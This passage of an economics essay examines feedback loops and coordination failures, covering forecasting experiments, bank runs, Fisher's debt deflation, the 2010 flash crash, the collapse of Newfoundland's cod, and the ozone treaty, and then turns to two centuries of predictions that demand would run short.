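Strong complementarity can also leave an economy with several equilibria, some worse for everybody than others. All firms might gain if all expanded, but no firm gains by expanding alone. Cooper and John call this a coordination failure, and the stag hunters who settle for hares are a small example. Several equilibria are possible only if the reaction curve has a slope of at least 1 somewhere, so that a player changes its action by at least as much as the others change theirs. With a constant slope of one half, complementarity produces a multiplier but only one equilibrium.

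When choices are strategic complements, restraint can spread as well as recklessness. *Biased-Belief Equilibrium* (2020) cites experiments by Potters and Suetens, who found significantly more cooperation in games with complements than in games with substitutes.

### The same market with the sign reversed

In 2003, economists in Amsterdam ran a test that isolates the direction of feedback. Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2004), in *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems*, divided 78 participants into thirteen groups of six and asked them to forecast a price over 50 periods. More accurate forecasts earned more money. In seven groups a higher average forecast raised the price, as when speculators buy shares that they expect to go up. In the other six it lowered the price, as when farmers who expect a good price grow more. Apart from small random shocks, the rules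 were:

Positive feedback: price = 20/21 × (average forecast + 3)

Negative feedback: price = 20/21 × (123 − average forecast)

Both markets have an equilibrium price of 60, and in both, a change of 1 in the average forecast moves the price by about 0.95. Yet the price usually settled near 60 before the tenth period in the markets with negative feedback. With positive feedback, it drifted slowly above and below 60, and in some groups it was unclear whether it would ever settle. A stray forecast by a single participant also disturbed the markets with positive feedback much more.

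Suppose everybody forecasts 70. Under the positive rule the price is 69.5, so the forecasters are almost exactly right and have little reason to change their minds. A shared mistake can therefore last a long time, because the forecasts move the price close to what they predicted. Under the negative rule the price is 50.5, and the forecasters all discover at once that they were badly wrong.

### Why a few irrational people can matter so much

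Haltiwanger and Waldman (1989), in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements*, showed that naive people have a disproportionate effect on the economy under complements, because sophisticated people who foresee what the naive will do gain by doing something similar. Under substitutes, sophisticated people gain by doing the reverse, which offsets the naive people's errors. Bomfim (2000), in *Heterogeneous Forecasts and Aggregate Dynamics*, built complementarity into a standard model of the business cycle and found that, if it is strong enough, even a minority who forecast by simple rules of thumb can make swings in output last longer.

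Fehr and Tyran (2005), in *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes*, review experiments on this point, including several of their own. In one, people in groups of four acted as firms that each chose a price between 1 and 30, and a firm generally did best to charge more when the others charged more. Halfway through, the experimenters cut the money supply by two thirds, which lowered the average equilibrium price from 18 to 6 but left everyone's real equilibrium payoff unchanged. All players received new payoff tables, so fully rational players would have cut their prices at once.

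When the tables showed real payoffs, prices reached the new equilibrium fairly quickly. Prices took much longer to get there in groups that saw the same payoffs in nominal terms, multiplied by the average price of the other firms. Some players had mistaken large numbers for large earnings, an error known as money illusion. While prices were out of equilibrium, players' incomes were roughly 50 per cent lower.

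To see how many people made the mistake themselves, Fehr and Tyran had single players face three computers that responded optimally, and told the players so. Prices then adjusted quickly, even with the nominal tables. Most people could evidently solve the problem, but in the all-human groups they expected others to keep prices high, so it made sense to do the same.

Another experiment compared complements with substitutes while holding real payoffs the same. In theory, if all four players expect last period's average price to recur, prices take 12 periods to reach the new equilibrium in either case. If one player instead correctly anticipates what the other three will do, prices take 11 periods under complements and 2 under substitutes. That player speeds up the adjustment under substitutes by setting a price far below the new equilibrium, which pulls the average down.

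Real players did even better than this under substitutes, with about 70 per cent moving straight to the new equilibrium price. Fehr and Tyran suggest that people lose more from mistakes under substitutes, which gives them a stronger reason to think. If so, complementarity does harm in two ways, by amplifying errors and by making people lose less from their own.

Language models can fall into the same pattern. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) had them forecast prices in a positive-feedback market for an asset worth 60. Among copies of itself, Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model since overtaken by newer ones, always forecast exactly 60. When placed with five trend-following agents, it began predicting what the others would predict, which made the price swings worse. It earned 536 points a period, against 388 for the trend-followers. GPT-5 Mini, an OpenAI model, dampened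 the swings in the same position but earned only 320. In a market of six different models, bubbles, defined as prices staying above 300 for at least three periods, formed in about half of 50 runs, although only two of the six models produced bubbles on their own.

### Falling gain and late brakes

A bubble in that market is consistent with the formula, even though a rise of 1 in the average forecast lifts the price by only 0.95, because the loop's gain also depends on how forecasters respond to the price. If they raise their forecasts by 1.5 for each rise of 1 in the price, the gain of the whole loop is 0.95 × 1.5, or about 1.4. The gain can therefore change whenever people change how they respond, even if the rules of the market stay the same.

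The gain can also fall as a loop uses up what feeds it, such as new buyers for an overpriced share. Suppose the gain starts at 1.2 and drops by 0.1 every round. The rounds are then 1, 1.2, 1.32, 1.32, 1.19, 0.95 and so on, and the loop has almost stopped after a dozen. The total is a little over 8, less than the 10 that a constant gain of 0.9 produces. So evidence that a loop is growing now, even at an increasing pace, doesn't prove that it will run away.

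The market in *Machine Spirits* also has a built-in brake. The asset pays a fixed dividend of 3 a period, while money in the bank earns 5 per cent, so the higher the price, the worse the dividend compares with bank interest. If everybody forecasts 60, the price is 60, but if everybody forecasts 600, the price is only 574. The brake gets stronger as the bubble grows, but agents who expect the price to jump by hundreds can overwhelm it. In many runs, the price climbed until it approached the experimenters' limit of 1,000 on forecasts.

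Even a policy strong enough to shrink a feedback loop can come too late. Suppose a loop has a gain of 1.5 and a policy cuts it to 0.5. If the policy takes effect after two rounds of growth, the total damage is 7 times the initial damage. If it takes effect after ten, the total is 229 times. Delay should therefore be measured in rounds. A law that takes two years to enact arrives after two rounds if each round takes a year, but after about 100 if each takes a week.

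Delay can make even a corrective feedback loop unstable. Farmers decide how much to plant long before they sell, so a high price this year may lead to a glut and a low price next year. If farmers expect the latest price to recur, these swings shrink only when supply responds less strongly to price than demand does. When supply responds more strongly, each correction is larger than the error it corrects, and the swings grow.

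Whatever counteracts a feedback loop needs enough capacity as well as speed. Fehr and Tyran describe markets in which many traders overvalued an asset because they misjudged probabilities. Traders who saw the mistake could sell only the two units they had started with, and the price stayed close to the mistaken valuation. In a separate experiment, traders could short sell, meaning they could each sell up to five borrowed units and buy them back later. Bubbles were much rarer and smaller than in similar markets without short selling.

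### Thresholds and the way back

A single loop can have a low gain at one level of activity and a high gain at another. Cooper and John adapt a model by the economist Peter Diamond, in which people produce something only if they expect to find a partner to trade with. Suppose, with invented figures, that a successful trade is worth 100 and that each person's cost of producing lies between 0 and 100, with costs near the middle the most common. If 60 per cent of people produce, each has a 60 per cent chance of finding a partner. Producing is then worth 60 on average, so everyone whose cost is below 60 will produce.

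If costs are spread symmetrically in a triangle around 50, 68 per cent of people take part. Trade is now more attractive, so participation climbs to 80, 92 and then 99 per cent. But if a scare reduces participation to 40 per cent, it falls further to 32, 20, 8 and then 1 per cent. The threshold is 50 per cent, where the gain is 2. Near full participation and near zero, the gain is below 1 and small disturbances die out.

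A community that has recovered from many small scares may therefore be no safer against a large one, because it has only experienced scares small enough to keep the gain low. Once participation has fallen to 40 per cent, people stay away because others do, so learning that the scare was unfounded does not bring them back.

Fehr and Tyran report a price-setting experiment with this structure, with a good equilibrium at low prices, a bad one at high prices, and an unstable one in between. Groups whose tables showed payoffs in real terms quickly found the good equilibrium, while groups with nominal tables drifted to the bad one. Several players tried to lead their groups back by setting very low prices for several periods, but this cost them a lot and they gave up. Almost all players eventually learned to choose the good equilibrium when their opponents were rational computers.

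Those players could have escaped if they had all moved together. A loop may also destroy what people would need to go back, as when a craft disappears with the last workers who know it. Agreeing to go back would then not be enough, so anyone who claims that a loss would be irreversible should specify whether people would be unable to coordinate a return or would no longer have the means for one.

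### Losses that are somebody else's gains

The formula gives the size of an effect, but part of that effect may be money changing hands. Suppose newcomers arrive in a town with 1,000 rented flats and raise the rent of each by 50 dollars a month. Tenants lose 50,000 dollars a month, and landlords gain 50,000. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, meaning an effect on others that works only through prices. The tenants may suffer, but the town as a whole loses no income. By contrast, if fumes from a factory make the tenants ill, nobody else gains the health they lose.

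Price-based externalities can reduce real output when markets do not adjust. Cooper and John point out that weak demand cannot cause coordination failures in an economy where everyone can sell any amount at the going price, because a firm that loses one customer sells to another. It can cause them when prices are rigid or when firms have some power over prices, because losing a customer may then leave a machine idle. Debt can also cause output to fall, as in the paradox of flexibility, where falling prices shift wealth from borrowers to lenders and reduce total output.

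Anyone who argues that lost sales will impoverish everybody therefore has to explain why prices, wages and interest rates will not adjust enough to attract other buyers. An argument about accidents doesn't need this explanation, because when a developer risks other people's lives, no change in prices transfers the lost safety to somebody else.

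## Feedback loops that ran unchecked, and what stopped them

Every runaway loop eventually runs out of money, fish or willing participants, so the practical concern is how much it destroys first. Checks were missing or came late for American bank failures and falling prices in the early 1930s, a stock market crash in 2010 and the collapse of Newfoundland's cod. In the fourth case, damage to the ozone layer, governments halted a collective harm in time. Because these famous cases were picked for how they ended, they can show how a loop escapes control and what stops it, but not how often such loops run away.

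### A run on a bank

A bank promises to return deposits on demand but lends most of the money for years. In 1983 the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published what is still the standard model of how this can lead to a run. (Peter Diamond, whose model has producers looking for trading partners, is a different economist.) *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond 2007) explains the model with 100 depositors who each put in 1 dollar.

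The bank invests the 100 dollars in projects that double the money by a second date but return only the original sum if sold at the first. A quarter of the depositors will need their money at the first date, and nobody knows beforehand who they will be. The bank promises 1.28 dollars to anyone who withdraws then and about 1.81 to anyone who waits. If only those 25 withdraw, the bank sells projects worth 32 dollars. The remaining 68 dollars grow to 136, enough to pay each of the other 75 depositors about 1.81.

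A depositor who could wait has to guess how many others will withdraw.

| Depositors who withdraw early | Projects the bank must sell (dollars) | Left for each depositor who waits (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32.00 | 1.81 |
| 40 | 51.20 | 1.63 |
| 56 | 71.68 | 1.29 |
| 57 | 72.96 | 1.26 |
| 70 | 89.60 | 0.69 |
| 79 or more | all 100 | 0 |

Waiting pays more than withdrawing 1.28 today as long as no more than 56 people withdraw. Anyone who expects 57 or more to withdraw should do so too, even though the bank's projects are sound. Each withdrawal leaves less for the rest and gives them a stronger reason to withdraw. In one equilibrium 25 people withdraw, and in the other all 100 do. Moving from the first to the second takes a large change in expectations, so Diamond thinks a run needs a signal that nearly everybody sees. A newspaper story can start a run even if many readers know it is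 false, because they may expect others to act on it.

A bank can stop a run by announcing that it will pay only the first 25 people at the first date. Those who wait are then certain to get their 1.81, so nobody has a reason to panic and the bank never has to refuse anyone. But if the number of people in real need varies, the bank may turn some of them away. Deposit insurance avoids that problem. A government can promise to pay every depositor in full because it can raise taxes, and if people believe the promise, it seldom has to pay for a panic.

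### How many runs ended in failure

Historically, runs seem to have destroyed sound banks less often than the model suggests. Correia, Luck and Verner's *Failing Banks* (2026) uses records of most American commercial banks from 1863 to 2024. Before deposit insurance existed, runs often preceded failures, but the banks that failed this way were mostly weak already, with mounting losses visible in their published accounts. Their review, *Bank Failures* (2026), adds that the sums recovered from failed banks were low, so most of those that suffered runs were probably insolvent anyway.

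The same three economists used a language model to search old newspapers for bank runs and found 3,984 between 1863 and 1934. According to Blockworks' *It's a wonderful bank*, most of these runs did not end in failure, and even among very weak banks only 59 per cent failed after a run. In the example, a run that passes the threshold always destroys the bank, so most real runs must have stayed below the threshold, or somebody stepped in.

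This counts against the idea that panic alone brought down thousands of sound banks in the early 1930s, but it does not explain why so many banks were unsound at the same time. Banks depend on borrowers repaying their loans, and falling prices were making it hard for American borrowers to do so.

### Debts that grew as people paid them

In 1933 the American economist Irving Fisher, in *The Debt-Deflation Theory of Great Depressions*, gave an account of how that could happen to a whole country at once. Simplified a little, the loop runs as follows:

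1. Lenders or borrowers take fright, and borrowers sell goods and property to pay off their loans.
2. Repaying bank loans reduces the amount of money on deposit, and people spend what is left more slowly.
3. Prices fall, so every dollar still owed is worth more in goods.
4. Firms' profits and net worth shrink. Some go bankrupt, and others cut output and jobs.
5. Frightened people hoard cash and take it out of banks, which call in more loans.
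6. More borrowers have to sell, which starts the next round.

A farmer who sells cattle to satisfy the bank hardly moves the price of cattle, and ends up owing less. When all farmers do so, the price drops, and they may end up owing more in terms of cattle than before. Whether they do depends on a race between repayment and prices. If debts fall by a fraction d and prices by a fraction p, then:

real debt afterwards = real debt before × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − p)

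If debts fall by 20 per cent and prices by 10 per cent, real debt falls by 11 per cent and the trouble eases. Fisher compared this to a boat that rocks and rights itself. If prices fall by a larger percentage than debts, each tip makes the boat tip further. Fisher estimated that by March 1933 Americans had cut their debts by about 20 per cent while the dollar's purchasing power had risen by about 75 per cent. Since 0.8 × 1.75 is 1.4, they owed about 40 per cent more in real terms than when they started.

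That 40 per cent depends heavily on the choice of prices. A dollar that buys 75 per cent more means that prices had fallen by 43 per cent. The St. Louis Fed's *How Bad Was the Great Depression?* (2013) gives a fall of 33 per cent for wholesale prices and 25 per cent for consumer prices. With these figures and Fisher's 20 per cent, the formula shows real debt growing by 19 and 7 per cent. Real debt grew on all of these measures, but for a household that bought at shop prices it grew much less than Fisher's figure suggests.

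The Depression still did enormous damage. Wheelock reports in *The Great Depression* that American output fell by a third between 1929 and 1933, that unemployment reached 25 per cent, and that about 7,000 banks failed, nearly a third of the banking system. (Other counts reach 9,000.) A Cengage Learning textbook (2014) shows output falling by 8.6 per cent in 1930, 6.5 per cent in 1931 and 13.1 per cent in 1932. At the end of 1931, with the decline slowing, a reasonable person could have concluded that the worst was over.

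### The brake that gold held back

The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, could have lent freely to banks under pressure and bought bonds to put money into circulation. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz later blamed the depth of the Depression on its failure to lend. The Federal Reserve held back partly because the United States had promised to exchange dollars for gold at a fixed price. When Britain abandoned its own promise in September 1931, investors began to doubt the American one, and the Federal Reserve raised interest rates during a slump to keep gold in the country.

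Intervention did work when it was tried. Fisher notes that the Federal Reserve's bond purchases revived prices and business from May to September 1932, after which the effort lapsed.

Franklin Roosevelt became president on 4 March 1933 and closed every bank in the country within days. According to NC ANCHOR's *What caused the Great Depression?*, a bank could reopen only with a government licence, and deposits then poured back. Federal deposit insurance did not start until January 1934, so it cannot have ended the panic, but it helps explain why no similar panic followed for decades. In April 1933 Roosevelt also took the dollar off gold, which freed the government to let prices rise again. Output did not regain its 1929 level until 1937.

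Leaving gold may have stopped the loop, or the economy may have hit bottom anyway. Fisher admitted that in the second case his theory must be badly wrong, and he proposed a test. If the theory is right, depressions should spread among countries that share a gold standard and largely spare those that leave it. A 1985 study by Barry Eichengreen and Jeffrey Sachs compared ten European countries and found that those that devalued their currencies early in the 1930s had generally recovered further by 1935. The sample is small and the countries differed in other ways, but the result is what Fisher's theory predicts and is some evidence against the view that recovery was due anyway.

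### Thirty-six minutes in May

The American slide took more than three years, whereas a loop among trading programs on 6 May 2010 lasted about 36 minutes. The SEC and the CFTC, the main American regulators of securities and futures, investigated it, and MarketWatch published an edited summary of their report in *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

The trouble began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each contract was then worth about 50,000 dollars. Worries about Greek debt had already made trading nervous when, at 2:32 in the afternoon, a mutual-fund company started to sell 75,000 contracts. It used a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent as many contracts as had been traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had used both human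 traders and programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

Among the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade very rapidly and avoid holding much for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts and then began to sell them, largely to one another. These trades counted as volume, so the program sold faster, which gave the traders more contracts to trade. Under a 9 per cent rule, such a loop grows by itself only if each contract sold leads to more than eleven trades (1 ÷ 0.09). That many was plausible, since in 14 seconds shortly after 2:45, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts and ended up holding only about 200 more.

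By then, buyers' orders in the E-mini had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of the morning's level, and the price fell 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds. At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers automatically stopped trading for five seconds, under a rule that applies when a cascade of waiting orders would push the price too far at once. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set a new opening price. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) calculate in *The Flash Crash* that the E-mini fell 5.1 per cent in the 13 minutes before the pause and rose 6.4 per cent in the 23 minutes after it.

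The mutual fund's program kept selling until about 2:51. It had sold some 35,000 contracts as the price fell, so it must have sold roughly 40,000 more, at a faster rate, as the price rose. Evidently the market could absorb this much selling once buyers were present. We can't be sure from one event that the pause brought them back, since they might have come back anyway for a price 5 per cent lower. But the pause did give people time to check whether anything had really changed, and Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more such pauses.

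A different kind of pause made things worse in the market for individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far. This is a sensible precaution for one firm, but when many firms stopped trading together, hardly anyone was left to buy. Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades made at such prices.

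Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders, who took much of the public blame, did not cause the crash but did worsen it. The researchers add, in the *Journal of Finance* version of the study, that these traders responded to price changes in the same way during the crash as on the three days before. Together with slower intermediaries, the traders never held more than 6,000 contracts net, a small fraction of the 75,000 for sale. Habits that do no harm on a calm day became dangerous when conditions changed, so studying each trader's behaviour on Wednesday would have given no warning of Thursday's crash.

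The plunge was not a catastrophe, though, as the main indices were already down by over 4 per cent before it and closed about 3 per cent down. Large sales do not usually end in such a plunge either. Two others at least as large had gone through the E-mini in the preceding twelve months without one. Regulators quickly introduced a five-minute trading halt for any large company's share that moves by 10 per cent within five minutes.

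### The cod of Newfoundland

Cod off Newfoundland and Labrador once supported one of the largest fisheries in the world. Catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026). Each boat's catch leaves less for the others, just as each cow on a common leaves less grass for the rest. The feedback loop comes from how the fish reproduce. Fewer adults produce fewer young, so the same catch takes a larger share of the fish that remain.

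In an invented example, a fish stock of 1,000 tonnes would grow by 20 per cent a year if nobody fished it, but a fleet catches 250 tonnes every year. The stock shrinks by 50 tonnes in the first year, then by 60, 72 and 86, because each loss also removes the growth those fish would have provided. Each year's loss is 1.2 times the last, so the loop has a gain of 1.2, and the fish are gone in the ninth year. If the fleet instead takes a quarter of the stock each year, it catches the same 250 tonnes in the first year, but the stock then shrinks by 5 per cent a year and about 630 tonnes remain after nine years. The fleet overfishes in both cases, but the decline accelerates only when the catch is fixed.

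A quota that follows the stock requires a good estimate of the stock, and Canada didn't have one. Cod crowd together as their numbers fall, and modern trawlers can find the crowds, so catches per hour at sea stayed high while the population dwindled. Officials based their estimates partly on those catch rates. Inshore fishers, who wait for cod to come to the coast, caught less and warned in the 1980s that the estimates were too optimistic. By 1989 government scientists had lowered their estimates and calculated that the usual fishing target would permit a catch of 125,000 tonnes. Ministers, who had to consider jobs in fishing towns, allowed 235,000.

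In July 1992 Canada closed the fishery for what ministers said would be two years. About 30,000 people lost their work. The spawning stock kept falling until 1995, and the closure lasted until 2024, apart from limited inshore fishing in most years.

Accounts differ on how much fishing contributed to the collapse. The biologists Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers argued in 1994 that overfishing, not cold water, had destroyed the stock. Fisheries and Oceans Canada now names both overfishing and extreme cold. Capelin, the small fish that cod eat, collapsed in 1991 and have never fully recovered. In the department's model, deaths from causes other than fishing rose from under a third of adult cod a year to more than nine in ten around 1992 to 1994. If that is right, fishing left the stock too weak to survive a bad spell, and cold and hunger then caused many of the deaths. Hunger would also help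 explain why the stock did not recover quickly after the closure, since a ban on cod fishing does not give cod more to eat.

In its latest assessment, from July 2026, Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes, up from 338,000 in 2024. It rates the stock as healthy, with a 70 per cent probability that it is above the cutoff for that category. That rating somewhat overstates the recovery. The fishery reopened in 2024 after the department revised its model and its danger threshold, although the stock had barely changed for eight years. According to the assessment, such revisions have improved the official status by more than the number of fish justifies. The increase since then looks real, though uncertain. The reported catch in 2025 was 28,000 tonnes, about 3.5 per cent of the 1968 peak.

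### Commons that lasted

The biologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that people who share a resource will ruin it unless the state controls it or divides it into private property. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom reviewed a large number of case studies and found many that contradicted this. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals that their users had managed for centuries.

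In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows to the common pasture in summer than they could feed over the winter. That tied each family's use of the pasture to something the neighbours could easily see. In Alanya, in Turkey, about a hundred fishers had been fighting over the best places to fish. They listed the sites by name and drew lots for them each September. Every day each boat moved on to the next site, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. The fishers enforced the system themselves, because whoever had the right to a good site that day would be there to defend it. The Alanya system shares out sites but does not limit the catch, so it is better evidence that people can stop fighting over a resource than that they can avoid depleting it.

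Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tend to have clear boundaries, rules that suit local conditions and that users can change, and monitoring by people who answer to the users. Punishments start small and get heavier, disputes are easy to settle, and governments leave the users free to organise. Real villagers can talk, watch one another and alter the payoffs, all of which are ruled out in the prisoner's dilemma of Hardin's herders.

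Ostrom's book includes failures, but she picked many of these commons because they had lasted, so they give no base rate either. They were small, with between 50 and 15,000 users, each in a single country. The cod fishery had few of the features on the list. Until Canada extended its fishing limits to 200 miles in 1977, fleets from across the Atlantic could take as much as they liked. Afterwards most users had little say in the rules, and nobody could count the fish directly, as villagers can count cows.

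### The ozone layer

Shared use has also been managed on a much larger scale than a village. Countries reached an agreement on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that mix through the whole atmosphere. CFCs were cheap, safe chemicals for refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields the ground from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Anyone who used a spray can got the whole benefit, while almost all of the harm fell on other people.

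CFCs from one country did a lot of harm in others, but there was hardly any feedback, since one country's spray cans gave no other country a reason to make more. The danger came from delay, because CFCs stay in the air for fifty to a hundred years and keep doing damage long after production stops.

In 1985 British scientists reported that a hole opened in the ozone layer over Antarctica every spring. Two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before researchers had established what caused the hole. The treaty required them to halve their use of CFCs in about a decade. Governments tightened the treaty as the evidence grew stronger, and by 1996 rich countries had stopped making CFCs almost entirely.

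The payoffs explain much of this. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion, and that the country would gain over $1.3 trillion by making the same cuts alone, mainly because fewer people would die of skin cancer. Even if the estimated gain was ten times too high, cutting CFCs was the better choice for the United States whatever other countries did. The two firms that lost by automating had the opposite incentive.

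Poorer countries had less to gain, and many wanted cheap refrigerators. The Montreal Protocol gave them ten extra years and, from 1990, money to pay for substitutes. It also banned trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that this ban changed countries' incentives. Once enough countries had joined, staying out meant losing suppliers and customers, so joining became the best choice for each of the rest. What could have been a prisoner's dilemma became closer to a stag hunt, in which each party does best by cooperating if enough others do.

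CFCs were easier to control because a handful of companies made most of the world's supply. The largest, DuPont, resisted controls for years but stood to sell the replacements too. Scientists can also detect cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 American scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and within a few years emissions had fallen back.

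A team led by the NASA scientist Paul Newman estimated in 2009 that without any controls, and with CFC production growing by 3 per cent a year, two thirds of the world's ozone would have gone by 2065. That would have been a catastrophe, but the comparison favours the treaty because it assumes that governments would otherwise have done nothing for eighty years as the ozone disappeared. With controls in place, a scientific panel convened by the United Nations expected in 2022 that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

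### What the runaway cases had in common

In all three runaway cases, people relied on a signal that no longer meant what they thought it did. The mutual fund's program treated high trading volume as a sign of willing buyers, but much of that volume came from traders passing the same contracts among themselves. Canadian officials took good catches as evidence that cod were plentiful. A debtor in 1932 could see the number of dollars owed falling, but could not as easily see that each dollar was becoming worth more.

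Individual caution did not stop any of these loops, and in the two financial cases it made them worse. Depositors withdrew their savings and trading firms switched off their computers to protect themselves, and in doing so they helped cause the collapses they feared. A fisher who stayed in port to spare the cod would have left them for other boats to catch. In each case the measure that worked, or at least stopped people from making things worse, applied to everyone at once: every bank closed on the same day, all trading in the E-mini stopped for the same five seconds, and Canada closed the whole fishery. It is therefore a fallacy of composition to expect a market to be safe because each firm in it has an emergency stop.

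The fastest of the three loops did by far the least harm, even though it left the least time to act. An automatic brake was already in place, and the companies behind the shares were worth as much after the crash as before it, so prices had a level to return to. The Federal Reserve and the Canadian government had years to act and the legal power to do so. Both held back because acting early would have sacrificed something they were trying to protect, the gold price in one case and the fishing towns in the other.

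## Predictions that demand would run short, from 1820 to the 2010s

For two centuries, economists and social critics have predicted that people would be unable to buy everything an economy could produce. Economies have mostly kept growing, and optimists about AI often take this as evidence that layoffs won't cause a lasting shortage of demand. But demand collapsed in the 1930s and fell short again after 2008, and several of the failed predictions had nothing to do with machines. How reassuring the record is depends on why each prediction failed.

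### The general glut

Britain fell into a slump after the Napoleonic Wars ended in 1815, and manufacturers struggled to sell their goods. In 1819, the Swiss economist Jean Charles Léonard de Sismondi argued that an economy could suffer a general glut, meaning too much of almost everything at once. The English economist Thomas Malthus also argued this in 1820.

Sismondi's account closely resembles modern arguments about AI. Each manufacturer installs machines and holds down wages to undersell the others, but workers are also customers, so together the manufacturers shrink their own market. Sismondi remarked sarcastically that the only thing left to wish for was a king alone in England, turning a crank while automata did all the country's work.

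Malthus worried about saving because he thought that when the rich save, they pay workers to produce more goods while buying fewer themselves. Like Foster and Catchings a century later, he assumed that savers invest their money and that the problem is a lack of buyers for the extra goods.

The French economist Jean-Baptiste Say and the English economist David Ricardo answered with what economists now call Say's law. It holds that people produce in order to buy, so every sale gives somebody the means to buy something else of equal value. A country may make too many hats and too few shoes, but the income from making everything is always enough to buy everything. Ricardo concluded that goods went unsold because producers had made the wrong things.

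This overlooks that a hatter who sells a hat may keep the money. If everybody wants to hold more money at once, goods of every kind go unsold. John Stuart Mill conceded this in an essay written around 1830, though he thought such a glut could only be temporary. He was broadly right about the nineteenth century. A crash in 1825 brought down dozens of English banks, and Sismondi took it as confirmation of his view. More crashes followed, but British output more than doubled between 1820 and 1870. Malthus and Sismondi were right that general slumps can happen, but they wrongly expected saving or machinery to cause a lasting one.

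### Ricardo's machines and the Engels' pause

During this dispute, Ricardo changed his mind about a separate question, whether machines benefit all classes. He had believed that they do, by making goods cheaper. But in the 1821 edition of his *Principles*, he called the substitution of machinery for labour "often very injurious to the interests of the class of laborers". The economist Wassily Leontief later quoted this passage in The New York Review of Books.

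In Ricardo's example, a capitalist starts each year with £13,000 worth of food and other necessities to pay workers, who produce £15,000 worth by the end of the year. The capitalist consumes the £2,000 profit and starts again. One year, half of the workers build a machine instead. The capitalist ends that year with a machine worth £7,500 and necessities worth £7,500, consumes the usual £2,000, and has only £5,500 left to pay workers. The capitalist is as rich as before, but more than half of the workers are no longer needed.

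Nothing goes unsold in this example. Ricardo still denied that demand could fail across the whole economy, and he opposed discouraging machinery because capital would then go abroad. He argued only that machines can hurt workers without hurting their employers. Sismondi's argument is more alarming because employers suffer in it too.

British wage data partly support Ricardo's worry. The economic historian Robert Allen calculated in 2009 that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Allen named this period Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent, which closed most of the gap that had opened between them.

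Demand did not collapse during the pause, because other people spent the money that workers didn't get. Suppose wages made up 60 of every 100 pounds of output in 1780. If the same prices apply to output and wages, Allen's figures imply that by 1840 output had risen to 146 and wages to 67, so everybody else's income had almost doubled, from 40 to 79. Owners put much of this into mills, machines and later railways, and foreigners bought a large part of the cotton cloth. Allen's explanation is that the new techniques first made capital scarce and profitable, and owners then reinvested their profits until there was enough capital to raise the demand for workers.

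Gregory Clark, another economic historian, estimates that wages grew faster, which would make the pause shorter and milder. If Allen is right, two generations of workers gained little even though demand never ran short. The period is therefore much less reassuring about wages than about sales.

### Hansen and the end of the frontier

In the 1930s demand failed for years, as bank failures and falling prices reinforced each other, and this time the optimists were wrong. According to *Forecasting the Depression*, both the Harvard Economic Service and Yale's Irving Fisher were systematically too optimistic in 1929 and the early 1930s, although nothing in their data showed that the optimism was unwarranted. (Fisher published his theory of debt and deflation only afterwards.)

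Some writers blamed machines for the unemployment. Stuart Chase, whose book gave the New Deal its name, suggested a moratorium on inventions for at least a decade. The recovery counts against that diagnosis, because workers found jobs again when demand returned, even though the machines were still there. As the United States armed itself in 1940 and 1941, unemployment fell from 7.7 million to 3.4 million, according to a history of the New Deal by the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank. The army took some of the unemployed, but industrial production also rose to 25 per cent above its 1920s peak.

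Alvin Hansen, a Harvard economist and an influential follower of Keynes, also thought it a great error to blame technology. In a speech to the American Economic Association in December 1938, he gave a different reason to expect chronic unemployment, and his theory became known as secular stagnation. New territory and a growing population had prompted roughly half of the investment that absorbed people's savings in the nineteenth century, but the frontier had closed and population growth was slowing. New technology could still prompt investment, but Hansen saw little prospect of another industry needing as much capital as railways or cars. He concluded that the government would have to spend heavily and permanently.

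Births surged after the war instead, and private investment reached 17.9 per cent of output in 1948, compared with nearly 16 per cent in the late 1920s. The economist Alan Sweezy defended Hansen by arguing that the federal government had also grown. Hansen had predicted stagnation unless government played a larger role than before the Depression, when federal purchases were about 6 per cent of output. The Cato Institute replies that government spending at all levels was only slightly higher as a share of output in the first years after the war than before it. That is a good answer for the late 1940s but a weaker one for the late 1950s, when the federal share was more than twice its level in the Depression.

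### The depression that did not follow the war

The best-documented mistake was about the end of the Second World War. In 1943 the economist Paul Samuelson warned that if the war ended suddenly and the US government rushed to send soldiers home, lift price controls and cut its deficit, the result would be "the greatest period of unemployment and industrial dislocation" any economy had ever faced.

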